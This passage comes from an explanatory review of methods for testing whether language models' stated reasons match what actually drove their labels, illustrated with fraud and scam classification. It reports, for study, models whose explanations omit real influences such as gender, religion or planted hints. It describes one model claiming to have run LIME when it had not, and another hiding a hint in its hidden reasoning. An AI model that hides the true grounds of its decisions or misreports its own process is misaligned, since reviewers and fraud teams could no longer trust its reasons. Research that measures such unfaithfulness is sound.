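Here h is the share of label-changing edits that the reasons mention, f is the share of other edits that they mention, and k is the number of label-changing edits divided by the number of other edits. Suppose a model's reasons mention 80% of the edits that change its label and 10% of those that don't. If half of all edits change the label, phi is 0.70. If only 1.4% do, which was the rate for Qwen2.5-72B on one dataset, phi is 0.26. The reasons are equally informative in both cases, so a fraud team can fairly compare two models by phi only if the edits change both models' labels at about the same rate.

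To get around this, the researchers asked for explanations of several lengths, from very concise to very comprehensive. Across all these lengths, they measured how well an explanation's mention of an edit distinguished influential edits from those that had no influence. Larger models did better within each family. However, these were common-sense tasks, on which an accurate model's real reason is usually one that people would accept. The researchers warn that the results may not carry over to decisions whose real reasons people would disapprove of.

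### Concepts instead of single words

The reasons models give for fraud labels usually cite something broader than an adjective, such as the pay, the sector or the missing employer. *Walk the Talk?* tests parts of the input like these, which it calls concepts.

Its opening example is the GPT-3.5 hiring experiment. Candidate A was an intelligent, compassionate 54-year-old man. Candidate B was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. In 100 answers that named a candidate, the model preferred B for the nursing job 74% of the time. After the researchers swapped the genders, it chose A, now the woman, 70% of the time. To explain its choices, it cited traits and skills in about 84% of answers, age in about two thirds, and gender in none. It used age to justify either choice, crediting the younger woman with energy and stamina in one explanation and the older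 woman with life experience in another.

The full method works as follows:

1. A second model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a text and sorts them into broad categories such as identity and behaviour.
2. The second model writes changed copies of the text, each with one concept removed or replaced.
3. The model under test answers each copy, and the original, 50 times.
4. For each concept, the researchers calculate how far the changes moved the answers.
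5. GPT-4o reads the explanations and judges which concepts they present as influences.
6. The researchers correlate the effects with the rates of mention.

The effect in step 4 is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

effect = sum over answers of P(answer | changed text) × ln [P(answer | changed text) ÷ P(answer | original text)]

The divergence is 0 if the change makes no difference and positive otherwise. For the gender swap, it is 0.42. If a concept is changed in several copies of the text, the researchers average the effects. Faithfulness is the correlation, across the concepts in one text, between a concept's effect and how often the explanations mention it. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is highest when the explanations mention influential concepts often and those with little effect rarely.

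### A worked trafficking example

Take an invented advertisement for female massage workers that names no employer and is vague about pay. A model gives RISKY a probability of 0.90. The tester makes four changes, one at a time:

| Change | P(RISKY) afterwards | Effect | Reasons that mention the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massage work becomes warehouse work | 0.40 | 0.751 | 10% |
| The worker's sex is no longer stated | 0.70 | 0.154 | 0% |
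| The pay becomes clear | 0.88 | 0.002 | 90% |
| The employer's name appears | 0.89 | 0.001 | 80% |

For the change of sector, the effect is

0.40 × ln(0.40 ÷ 0.90) + 0.60 × ln(0.60 ÷ 0.10) = −0.324 + 1.075 = 0.751

The average effect is 0.227 and the average rate of mention is 0.45. To get the correlation, the tester multiplies each concept's deviations from these two averages, adds up the products, and divides by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared deviations:

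−0.3307 ÷ √(0.3815 × 0.65) = −0.66

The reasons mostly cite the concepts that least affected the label. A reviewer would expect the probability of RISKY to fall once the employer stated the pay, but it hardly changes. The numbers are made up, though the classifier that Zhou and colleagues trained did mark most massage advertisements as risky.

The score also falls when reasons cite concepts that have little effect on the label. If 90% of the reasons mentioned the sector instead of 10%, the correlation would rise only to 0.19, because the reasons would still leave out the worker's sex and cite the pay and the employer. Using the total variation distance instead of the divergence would change the original correlation to −0.79. A correlation over four concepts is crude, and a fraud team can learn more from the table than from the score.

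### Pooling across texts

The example assumes the probabilities are known, but a tester has to estimate them from a limited number of answers. With 50 answers to each version, random variation alone would produce an apparent effect of roughly 0.02 on average, about ten times the real effect of clear pay. Distinguishing 0.90 from 0.88 with any confidence would take about 2,000 answers to each version.

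Matton and colleagues reduce the noise by fitting one statistical model to the answers from the whole dataset. It assumes that concepts in the same category have effects of similar size, though not necessarily in the same direction. For example, if a worker's sex strongly affects the labels of most advertisements, the estimate for another advertisement shifts towards a strong effect, which may push the label towards RISKY or SAFE. They estimate the correlations in a similar way, because three or four concepts in one text are too few for a reliable correlation. This method pulls the estimate for a truly unusual text too close to the average.

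They tested 30 questions from Turpin's social-bias task and 30 medical licensing exam questions about patients. The brackets give 90% credible intervals, which have a 90% probability of containing the true score according to the statistical model.

| Model | Social-bias task | Medical task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |
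| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |

The small model Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.81 on the social-bias task. Matton and colleagues conclude that less capable models gave more faithful explanations on that task, which is the opposite of what Siegel and colleagues found. The intervals overlap so much that the order of the models could easily be due to chance. If the order is real, the difference between the tasks probably explains why the two findings disagree. Unlike common-sense questions, the social-bias questions tend to elicit choices that a model is unlikely to justify openly. Labelling job advertisements that mention sex or nationality seems closer to the social-bias task.

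Caution can also produce unfaithful explanations. One question described a Black man fidgeting with his pockets and a White woman asking about prices, and asked who was trying to buy drugs. GPT-4o nearly always answered that it couldn't tell. Without race and gender in the question, it chose the person asking about prices 95% of the time, up from 8%. Its explanations never mentioned identity as an influence. A fraud model might likewise avoid marking an advertisement RISKY because it names a nationality, but explain only that the evidence is ambiguous.

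On a medical question about a young woman who had collapsed, the fact that she was alert had the largest effect on Claude's choice of treatment (0.32), but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations. It always cited her vital signs, which a doctor would readily accept as a reason but which had an effect of 0.07.

The method can also identify faithful explanations. Five of the social-bias questions had clear answers, such as who stayed in the car when the text states that one person stayed in the driver's seat. All three models scored about 0.95 on these. But a high score doesn't mean that the cited concept had much influence, because the correlation compares concepts only with each other. On a question about who was being productive in an office, GPT-4o's explanations scored 0.80 even though no concept had an effect above 0.03.

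### Results from 2026

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent work to fraud labelling. The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, on decisions about job applicants, loans and university admissions. A language model proposed concepts that might matter and wrote paired versions of each application. The researchers then looked at the pairs where the decision changed. They reported a hidden influence if the changes leaned significantly in one direction and the reasoning cited the concept in no more than 30% of those pairs.

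Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about religion. It treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the rejected application, but as outweighed by good credit in the approved one, though the ratio was the same. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

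Several other influences were unrelated to identity. Two Gemma 3 models approved 3 to 5 points more loans when the application was formal in tone or showed good English, usually without citing either. A fraud model could easily respond to the same features of a message while giving deadlines and payment methods as its reasons. Hidden influences were the exception, however. On loans, the filter that removes concepts cited in the reasoning eliminated 97% of the candidates for QwQ-32B, one of the seven models.

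To check the method, the researchers instructed a model to favour or disfavour particular concepts, either secretly or openly. The method detected 34 of the 40 secret preferences and correctly flagged none of the 40 open ones. It would probably miss a cue that makes some texts look riskier and others safer, because it tests for a shift in one direction. The effect measure that Matton and colleagues use would detect such a cue.

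Other recent work uses planted hints. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. All of these models write hidden working before their visible answer. In the 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested, Young searched both texts for words related to the hint:

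| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Hidden working only | 55.4% |
| Hidden working and visible answer | 32.4% |
| Neither | 11.8% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |

Someone who read only the visible answer would therefore find the hint mentioned in about a third of cases. The share of cases that mentioned it only in the hidden reasoning was 20% for Qwen3.5-27B and 95% for Step-3.5-Flash. Results also varied by type of hint. When models followed the professor's hint, they mentioned it in both the hidden reasoning and the visible answer 59% of the time.

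These percentages are rough. Some of the search words, such as "source" and "pattern", appear in many answers that have nothing to do with a hint. Young also counted a model as influenced whenever it gave the hinted wrong answer, and some models would have given that answer anyway. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) avoids this problem by hinting only at answers the model did not choose without the hint.

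That paper also argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This has some merit, because a short reason has to leave things out, and what it does cite may still have affected the label. But the argument is less convincing when the reason omits the largest influence and includes several small ones, as in the massage example.

Researchers also disagree on what counts as a mention. Suppose a reason includes the sentence, "The worker's sex played no part in this label." Arcuschin and colleagues would count this as citing the worker's sex, because the reader at least learns that the model considered it. Matton and colleagues would not, because the sentence denies any influence. If the worker's sex did change the label, the sentence is false, so Matton and colleagues' rule is safer for a fraud team. *Lie to Me* (2026) shows how much such choices affect measured faithfulness.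 Two automatic judges read the same responses to hints, and one found 69.7% of them faithful while the other found 82.6%.

Small models can do very badly on these tests. Cheah and colleagues found correlations near zero for Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B before special training, so whether an explanation mentioned an inserted phrase was almost no help in predicting whether the phrase had mattered. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026.

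### Masking the words a model cites

A tester can also start from the reason and remove what it cites. If those words drove the label, its probability should drop:

drop = P(label | text) − P(label | text with the cited words masked)

Brandl and Eberle (2024) tested models' reasons for forced labour labels in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*. They used 989 news articles in which people had marked passages showing any of the International Labour Organization's 11 warning signs. For each of the four most common signs, they asked four open models whether an article contained evidence of it. When a model correctly answered yes, they asked it to copy out the evidence. They then masked that text in the article and measured the probability of the answer again. For comparison, they did the same with the passages people had marked, the words picked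 out by an attribution method, and random words.

Masking the models' own choices lowered the probability about as much as masking those of the human annotators or the attribution method. Brandl and Eberle see this as encouraging, since a model's quotations are far easier to obtain than attribution scores. But the annotators were looking for evidence of forced labour and knew nothing about these models. If masking their choices has about the same effect, the quotations reveal little about the model that a careful reader couldn't have guessed.

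For abuse of vulnerability, Llama 3.1 also quoted more text than people marked, 23% compared with about 5%. Masking more text should lower the probability more, so an equal drop is a worse result for the model than it looks. Brandl and Eberle limited the length of the quotations for short film reviews but not for these articles.

The models were also not very good at the task. Their accuracy was between 39% and 65% for abuse of vulnerability, and about 90% for physical and sexual violence. But each sign appeared in only 117 to 256 of the articles, so a program that always answered no would be right 74% to 88% of the time. Masking had less effect for abuse of vulnerability than for violence, perhaps because words like "harassment" clearly indicate violence and no comparable words indicate vulnerability. Many trafficking cues are vague in the same way.

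The four models, from the Llama and Mistral families, are now old, and they copied words from the input instead of writing explanations. Masking can show that the quoted words mattered, but not whether a sentence about them is true. "The pay is suspiciously high" and "the pay is reassuringly clear" could both be based on the same figure, and masking that figure would give both the same score.

### When the edit misleads

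All of these tests depend on the edit changing what the tester meant to change and nothing else. Random insertions are the least reliable. Siegel and colleagues used a language model to rank their insertions by how natural they sounded. Even the top 20% included many very unnatural sentences, so they kept only the top 5%. Edits written by a language model are better but still contain errors. Matton and colleagues checked 50 from each task and found errors in 6% and 10%, including edits that changed a concept in one sentence and left it in another. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42% of the proposed concepts after a quality check showed that their edits changed too much else.

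Some details can't be changed in isolation. If a tester changes massage work to warehouse work, a monthly income of $12,000 becomes absurd rather than just surprising, and a request for a "good image" makes no sense. The label may then change because the posting has become strange. The tester can try several replacement sectors and rewrite the details that no longer fit, but then the test measures the combined effect of all the edits. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that the choice of edits also matters when testing whether reasons help people predict a model's labels.

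Another difficulty is that a model can often infer what the tester has deleted. The young woman who collapsed had anorexia, and every explanation from all three models cited it. Yet deleting the statement that she was anorexic had an effect of no more than 0.04. The text still said that she refused meals and called herself fat, so the diagnosis was obvious without the word. The test therefore counted the eating disorder as a cited reason with little effect, although it may well have been the main reason for the answers. In the massage example, deleting the worker's sex would do little if the word "masseuse" stayed in the text. Replacing a concept works better than deleting it in such cases, because a statement such as "Men and women may apply" overrides the hint in the job title.

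Even when the edit works perfectly, removing one cue can leave the label unchanged because another cue is enough to produce it, as when a model returns SCAM for either a web address or a deadline. If a model follows the few-shot rules for job advertisements, a posting with three warning signs stays RISKY whichever one the tester removes, so a reason that correctly lists all three would seem to cite only details that had no effect on the label.

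This could reverse the conclusion about the massage advertisement. Clear pay alone lowered the probability of RISKY to 0.88, and the employer's name alone lowered it to 0.89. If the two together lowered it to 0.35, their joint effect would be 0.89, larger than the effect of the sector. The reasons that cited pay and the missing employer would then have been largely right, though they would still have left out the sector and the worker's sex.

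Matton and colleagues suggest that future work change several concepts at once. The number of answers needed grows quickly, since ten cues form 45 pairs, and 50 answers for each pair come to 2,250 answers about one advertisement. Shapley-based scores, such as the one that Parcalabescu and Frank use, address the same problem by averaging over many combinations. A check that needs fewer answers is to make one extra version of the text that changes everything the reason cites. If the label stays the same, something the reason leaves out is enough to produce it.

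## Comparing reasons with attribution scores

Changing one detail at a time can miss a cue's effect when another cue is enough to produce the label. Attribution methods deal with this by hiding many combinations of words and dividing credit for the label among the individual words. A tester can then compare the words that received credit with the words that led the model to write its reason.

### Shapley values

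The best-known way of dividing the credit comes from game theory. The tester hides every word of a message, usually by putting a blank token in its place. The words then return one at a time in random order, and the tester records how much the label's probability rises as each one comes back. A word's Shapley value is its average rise:

value of word j = average over all orders of [P(label | earlier words and j) − P(label | earlier words)]

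Suppose P(SCAM) is 0.90 when the message contains a web address, a deadline or both, and 0.10 otherwise. Treating each detail as one word leaves only two orders to average:

| Order of return | Rise from the address | Rise from the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Address, then deadline | 0.80 | 0 |
| Deadline, then address | 0 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Both details now get credit. The values also add up, since 0.10 + 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.90. A negative value means the word lowers the model's score for the label.

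However, the values don't show how the details combine. Each detail would also get 0.40 in a model that returned SCAM only when both were present, and in a model where each detail separately added 0.40 to the label's probability. Deleting the deadline would leave that probability at 0.90 in the original model, but would cut it to 0.10 in the second model and 0.50 in the third.

The highest-scoring words in scam emails are often the obvious ones. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives the example of an email promoting a pyramid-style selling scheme, in which "MONEY" and "Opportunity" pushed the model strongly towards the SPAM label.

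Exact Shapley values take too much computation for most messages, because even 30 tokens form more than a billion combinations. Testers therefore estimate them from a random sample of combinations. Parcalabescu and Frank use 2N + 1 combinations for an input of N tokens, or 201 for 100 tokens.

### How CC-SHAP compares the label with the reason

The same calculation works for any token that the model writes, including the tokens of a reason. CC-SHAP uses this to produce two lists of scores over the same input:

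1. Calculate each input token's Shapley value for the label, then divide by the sum of the absolute values so that lists of different sizes are comparable.
2. Do the same for every token of the reason, and average the results into one list.
3. Measure how closely the two lists agree, using cosine similarity.

With a for the label's scores and b for the reason's, the last step is:

cosine similarity = sum of (a × b) ÷ √[(sum of a²) × (sum of b²)]

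The result is 1 if the lists have the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if words that favoured the label counted against the reason.

| | "Urgent" | "confirm" | "PIN" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for the label | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Scores for the reason | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The products add up to 0.07 + 0.04 + 0.07 = 0.18, and the squares in each list add up to 0.54, so the similarity is 0.18 ÷ 0.54, or 0.33. The label depended mostly on "Urgent", while the model's written reason depended mostly on "PIN".

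The second list shows which words prompted the reason, but not what the reason claims about them. "The message asks for a PIN" and "The message does not ask for a PIN" would both depend heavily on "PIN", so CC-SHAP might score them alike even though one is false. In exchange, as Parcalabescu and Frank point out, nobody has to judge whether a reason mentions a cue.

Words that affect everything the model writes can also inflate the score. Suppose the message began with "Subject" and this word received half the credit in both lists, with the other three words sharing the rest in the same proportions as before. The similarity would rise from 0.33 to 0.77, even though the label and the reason still depended on opposite ends of the message.

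Parcalabescu and Frank tested CC-SHAP on 11 open models, with 100 examples from each of five tasks. In their main results, average scores for reasons written after the answer ranged from −0.19 to 0.25. Chat-trained versions of Llama 2 and Mistral mostly scored higher than the base versions, and model size made no clear difference. These models are now old, but CC-SHAP is still in use, for example in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026).

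### Forty emails

Kuikel, Piplai and Aggarwal (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability*, applied CC-SHAP to 20 phishing emails and 20 legitimate ones. The legitimate emails came from employees of the energy company Enron.

| Model | CC-SHAP, phishing | CC-SHAP, legitimate | Phishing caught | Legitimate emails recognised |
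|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.95 | 0.97 | 6 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| WizardLM-2 (7B) | 0.12 | 0.19 | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The two Llama models scored about 0.96 for self-consistency on phishing but caught 40% and 30% of it, while WizardLM scored 0.12 and caught 80%. Kuikel and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and self-consistency.

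The sample is small, but it supports some of these findings. The 95% confidence intervals for the share of phishing caught are about 22% to 61% for Llama 2, 15% to 52% for Llama 3 and 58% to 92% for WizardLM. WizardLM probably catches more phishing than Llama 3, but the two Llama models differ by only two emails, which is too few to rank them. The gap in CC-SHAP is too large to be chance. The trade-off is claimed for models in general, but the evidence comes from only three models, two of them from the same family.

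A much larger dataset suggests that accuracy and this kind of consistency are unrelated. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) scored 428,000 explanations of more than 85,000 answers from two Llama models, using attribution methods that need less computation than Shapley values. The average scores for right and wrong answers differed by at most about 0.01, and which group scored higher varied.

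The scores near 1 in the phishing study also need an explanation. Like Kuikel and colleagues, Parcalabescu and Frank tested Llama 2 (7B) without chat training, but they got averages of −0.11 to −0.04 on their main tasks. The jump from about zero to 0.97 could come from the difference between emails and those tasks, from how the newer program hides tokens, or from words that dominate both lists. The Llama models also called most of the emails legitimate (32 and 34 of the 40), so their labels may have depended little on the wording. A simple control would score each label against a reason written for a different email. If the mismatched reasons also scored 0.96, the high scores would not depend on the reasons.

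A label can be wrong even when its CC-SHAP score is high. Llama 2 labelled one of the emails, a fake Chase Bank survey, as legitimate, explaining that the sender's name matched the company in the subject line and that the link led to a secure site. This wrong label had the highest score of the three, 0.99. WizardLM labelled the email as phishing, giving as one reason that the sender's address did not belong to Chase, and scored 0.29.

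### What models expect a feature to do

*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution scores with models' statements about features of financial records. Four small open models estimated the chance that a company would go bankrupt, a borrower would repay a loan, or a financial worker's licence would lapse. For 250 records per task, the researchers calculated how much each feature moved the estimate. They classed a feature's effect as positive if higher values tended to raise the estimate, negative if higher values tended to lower it, and neutral if there was hardly any relationship.

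The researchers then gave each model the name of a feature and asked whether the feature's impact on the task would be positive, neutral or negative. Random guessing would match the measured direction 33% of the time.

| Model | Matches, answer only | Matches, answer with explanation | Features matched, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% | 57.2% | 27 of 47 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6% | 47.2% | 21 of 47 |
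| Mistral-7B | 28.9% | 37.2% | 16 of 47 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.0% | 29.4% | 14 of 47 |

The percentages give the three tasks equal weight, although the tasks have different numbers of features. With 47 features, random guessing would usually produce between 9 and 22 matches, so only Gemma clearly did better than chance. AlMarri and colleagues call the benefit of asking for an explanation moderate but consistent, although it amounted to nine extra matches out of 188, and none for Llama.

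The researchers suggest that a model given feature names such as "profit" or "liabilities" answers from the usual associations of those words, regardless of how it uses the numbers. They propose replacing the names with neutral codes to reduce this effect. Doing so would also be a good test of their explanation.

The wording of the question may also explain some of the mismatches. In the bankruptcy task, the "positive" class is going bankrupt. A model that treats high profit as a sign of safety could reasonably call its impact positive, meaning good for the company, and the researchers would count this as an error. In the loan task, where the positive class is the good outcome, answers given with an explanation matched 52% of the time, compared with 36% for bankruptcy. This difference is consistent with the wording causing some mismatches, but doesn't prove it.

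A bigger limitation for studying written reasons is that the models answered about features in general, without seeing a record or an estimate. The question also did not ask what they had done. The low match rates therefore show that these models are poor at forecasting how a feature will affect their estimates, but not that a reason for one loan decision would be wrong.

Plunkett obtained better results by asking models how they weighed each attribute in their own choices. In those experiments with trained-in preferences, the weights GPT-4o reported correlated at 0.54 with the weights measured from its decisions, before any training in self-report. GPT-4o is also much larger than the four financial models.

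In *Whose Alignment?* (2026), Claude rated an applicant's status as a foreign worker as a strong influence in 56.8% of individual credit decisions, but a statistical model fitted to the decisions gave that attribute little weight. A reviewer who relied on Claude's ratings would suspect more discrimination than the decisions showed. The loan experiments by Arcuschin and colleagues showed the opposite error, in which the stated reasons left out factors that influenced the decisions.

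### Evidence borrowed from a simple classifier

A cheaper approach is to compare reasons with a classifier whose workings anyone can inspect. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* trained linear classifiers, which give each word a fixed weight for each label and add up the weights. In each text, the five words with the largest positive contributions form a list of evidence for the classifier's label, and the five with the largest negative contributions form a list of evidence against it. The measure is how many of those words appear in a language model's explanation:

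coverage = listed words that the explanation mentions ÷ all listed words

The language model was DeepSeek-R1, which labelled more than 100,000 texts. The figures below use logistic regression as the linear classifier.

| Texts | Words for, right labels | Words for, wrong labels | Words against, right labels | Words against, wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of things such as albums and companies | 52% | 30% | 12% | 21% |
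| News items | 53% | 47% | 15% | 25% |
| Film reviews | 28% | 21% | 13% | 20% |

When DeepSeek-R1 labeled a text correctly, its explanations mentioned more of the words that supported the label and fewer of the words that counted against it. The paper takes this as a sign that the explanations are based on evidence in the text rather than made up.

The pattern could also arise because the lists depend on the label that the linear classifier chose. Suppose DeepSeek-R1 wrongly files a business story under sport and the linear classifier gets it right. The sporting words in the story then count as evidence against the business label, so an explanation that cites them in support of DeepSeek-R1's label will score badly, even if they did produce that label.

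The linear classifier may also rely on different words from the language model. When the researcher removed the strongest supporting words from the news items, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 84.8%, against 85.4% after removing random words. AlMarri and colleagues similarly compared language models with a conventional classifier trained on the financial data, and it agreed with them on the direction of a feature's effect only 55% to 60% of the time, when chance would give about 50%. A fraud team could use a linear classifier to check whether reasons cite words that are common in known scams, but this would test the quality of the evidence more than faithfulness. The researcher also describes the measure as alignment with outside evidence, not as direct faithfulness.

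### Self-consistency or faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank treat CC-SHAP, like the other tests, as a measure of self-consistency, which is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

Many fraud reasons could be faithful without agreeing with the attribution scores. For example, a model may mark a job advertisement RISKY because it names no employer. The reason "no employer is named" would then be faithful, but the scores cannot show this directly because there is no employer's name to hide, and so no word to credit for its absence.

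The scores are also approximations, and different methods produce different ones. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, SHAP and another method, LIME, shared eight of their ten most important features, but their rankings of those eight were not significantly correlated. LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP. Whether an explanation names the most important factor correctly could therefore depend on which method is used to check it.

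The way of comparing the lists matters as well. Admoni and colleagues used both cosine similarity and Spearman's rank correlation, which considers only the order of the words:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ [m × (m² − 1)]

Here m is the number of words. For "Urgent: confirm PIN" the order is exactly reversed, so the rank correlation is −1, although the cosine similarity is 0.33. Their results for Llama 3.1 (8B) on common-sense questions show the same problem with real explanations:

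| Measure of agreement | LIME | Layer integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Rank correlation | 0.18 | 0.42 |

LIME hides words and fits a simple model to the changes in output, while the gradient method calculates how sensitive the output is to the numbers that represent each word. The model's explanations look more consistent under LIME when measured by cosine similarity, but far more consistent under the gradient method when measured by rank correlation. Admoni and colleagues prefer rank correlation because it separates better explanations from worse ones more clearly. That makes it more useful for choosing among explanations, but a higher score doesn't establish that an explanation is faithful. When they trained models to score higher under one attribution method, scores under the other did not improve.

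Hiding words also produces strange text. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that a model may refuse to answer such text or answer from general knowledge, so the scores would partly reflect how it reacts to gaps. The same objection applies to masking the words a model cites.

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* tested CC-SHAP on explanations that researchers had deliberately made faithful or unfaithful. They gave one copy of a model the false fact that Rihanna is a researcher and another copy the false fact that she is a lawyer. Both should deny that she is a singer, but for different reasons, so "she is a researcher" is faithful only for the first copy. CC-SHAP should score the faithful explanation higher, and it did so in 35% to 90% of pairs, depending on the task and the model, where chance is 50%. Both extremes came from the task where giving the models false facts seemed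 to work least reliably. Without that task, the range is 47% to 56%, which is close to chance. The models were small, and the researchers supplied the explanations, so results could differ for reasons that a model writes itself.

One argument for attribution is that it still identifies influences better than asking the model. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) compared the attribute that a model named as its main reason with the one that best predicted its choices. Removing the best predictor changed the choice in 186 of 314 cases (59%), while removing the stated reason changed it in 113 (36%).

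*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* found a similar gap in newer models, including ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models scored the importance of each part of two records, and attribution methods scored the same parts independently. The researchers then removed the top-scoring parts step by step and measured how much accuracy remained, so lower figures are better. The attribution methods averaged below 0.1, compared with 0.15 to 0.32 for the models' own scores for whole fields. When asked how it had arrived at its scores, ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME, but sometimes described the numbers as "illustrative placeholders".

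This comparison favours attribution somewhat, because methods that alter the input should do well on a test that removes parts of it. The models' explanations were also lists of scores instead of written reasons. In *From Scoring to Explanations*, Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) likewise found that when sentences were deleted from classroom transcripts, those chosen by SHAP typically changed quality ratings more than those chosen by language models. But they ran SHAP on smaller, specially trained models, so the two sets of sentences explain different systems.

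These results support using attribution to find out what influenced a label, but they give less support to reducing its comparison with a reason to a single score. For a fraud team, the lists of words that influenced the label and the reason are more useful than a measure of their similarity. If "PIN" prompted the reason but hiding it barely affects the label, a tester can change that word and check directly. Even this use is limited by computing time, since Parcalabescu and Frank needed about four minutes per example, which would come to 667 hours for 10,000 messages. The calculation also needs label probabilities, as the support score does.

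Settling whether the label and the reason share a cause would require evidence from inside the model. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) notes that some researchers have begun to look for this evidence with activation patching, which copies internal activations from one run into another to find out which of them change the output. If the same activations controlled both the SCAM label and the sentence about the web address, that would be stronger evidence of a shared cause than two similar lists of words.

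## Testing whether reasons help predict other labels, and whether the tests agree

Someone who knows why a model chose a label should be better at predicting its labels for similar inputs. Suppose a model labels the Northgate message SCAM, and an observer must predict its label for a copy that gives a phone number instead of a web address. Without a reason, the observer will probably predict SCAM, because the copy still threatens to pause the card. After reading "The message contains a web address, and only scams do", the observer should switch to SAFE, the label the crude rule returns. The reason about pressure tactics would leave the observer predicting SCAM, which is wrong.

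Researchers call this property simulatability, and they measure it by having the observer make each prediction twice:

gain = accuracy with the reasons − accuracy without them

The observer can be a person or another language model. The test works on closed models because it needs only their labels and reasons, not probabilities.

The observer has to predict the model's label even when that label is wrong. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) makes this explicit in its prompt for model observers, which states that the model's accuracy is imperfect and that the model answers the two questions in separate calls.

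### Reasons that give the label away

If the observer had to predict the label of the same input that the reason explains, label leakage would spoil this test as it does the support score, because "This is a scam" would be enough for a perfect result. Leakage is common. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* that about 85% of human-written explanations for one set of common-sense questions gave away the answer, as did about 97% of those for a set of sentence pairs.

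Their remedy was to have the observer guess the label from the reason alone. If the guess was right, they counted the reason as leaking. They then averaged the gains for the two groups:

adjusted score = ½ × (gain on leaking reasons + gain on other reasons)

Suppose 90 of 100 reasons leak. The observer's accuracy rises by 28 points on those and by 2 points on the other 10. The plain average is 25.4 points, while the adjusted score, which weights the two groups equally, is 15. Some of the 28 points still come from the leak, so the adjustment reduces its effect but doesn't remove it.

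Asking about a related input is a better solution, because the reason reveals only the first label, which the observer already knows. But the reason can still contain the answer to the second question. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used pairs of questions about the same Wikipedia passage. In one case, a model's reasoning about the first question noted that the passage didn't mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the second question asked when that office was founded. Given this reasoning, the observer correctly predicted that the model would give no answer.

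This may partly explain why step-by-step reasoning looked so useful in that experiment. It raised the observer's accuracy by 18 to 24 points, while short explanations written after the answer raised it by only about 3 to 4 points. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* reported an earlier experiment with yes/no questions, in which the two kinds of explanation were about equally useful.

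Student models avoid leaks in another way. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, compare this to applicants studying an admissions committee. They can read past applications and decisions, with or without the committee's explanations, but must predict new decisions from the applications alone. For a fraud model, the procedure would be:

1. Train one student on messages and the model's labels.
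2. Train a second student on the same messages and labels, plus the reasons.
3. Give both students new messages without reasons, and count how often each predicts the model's label.

The reason "This is a scam" no longer helps, since it teaches the second student nothing that the label didn't.

However, the result depends on how the student learns. Pruthi and colleagues tested the method on film reviews in which people had highlighted the words that supported their verdicts. A student trained on 600 reviews without highlights correctly predicted 75.5% of verdicts. Training the student to pay attention to the highlighted words raised this to 81.5%, but training it to reproduce the highlights as a second task gave 75.2%. Both approaches used the same highlights, so a low score may reflect a poor training method rather than poor explanations. Zhao and Daumé used students to evaluate written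 reasons about fake reviews. However, a student's score covers a whole collection of reasons and doesn't show which ones are bad.

### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* is the largest recent test of reasons on related inputs. It uses records from six datasets, which cover heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income and bank marketing. All the records are real except the staff records, which are synthetic. The researchers turned each record into a short description and asked a model for a yes/no judgement, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and an explanation.

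The related input was another record from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol. Using existing records avoids the impossible cases that automatic edits can create, such as a woman in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. The researchers mixed records with different true outcomes so that the related inputs would not all belong to one class. A seventh dataset contained invented dilemmas about self-driving cars, paired so that the same types of people appeared in different numbers.

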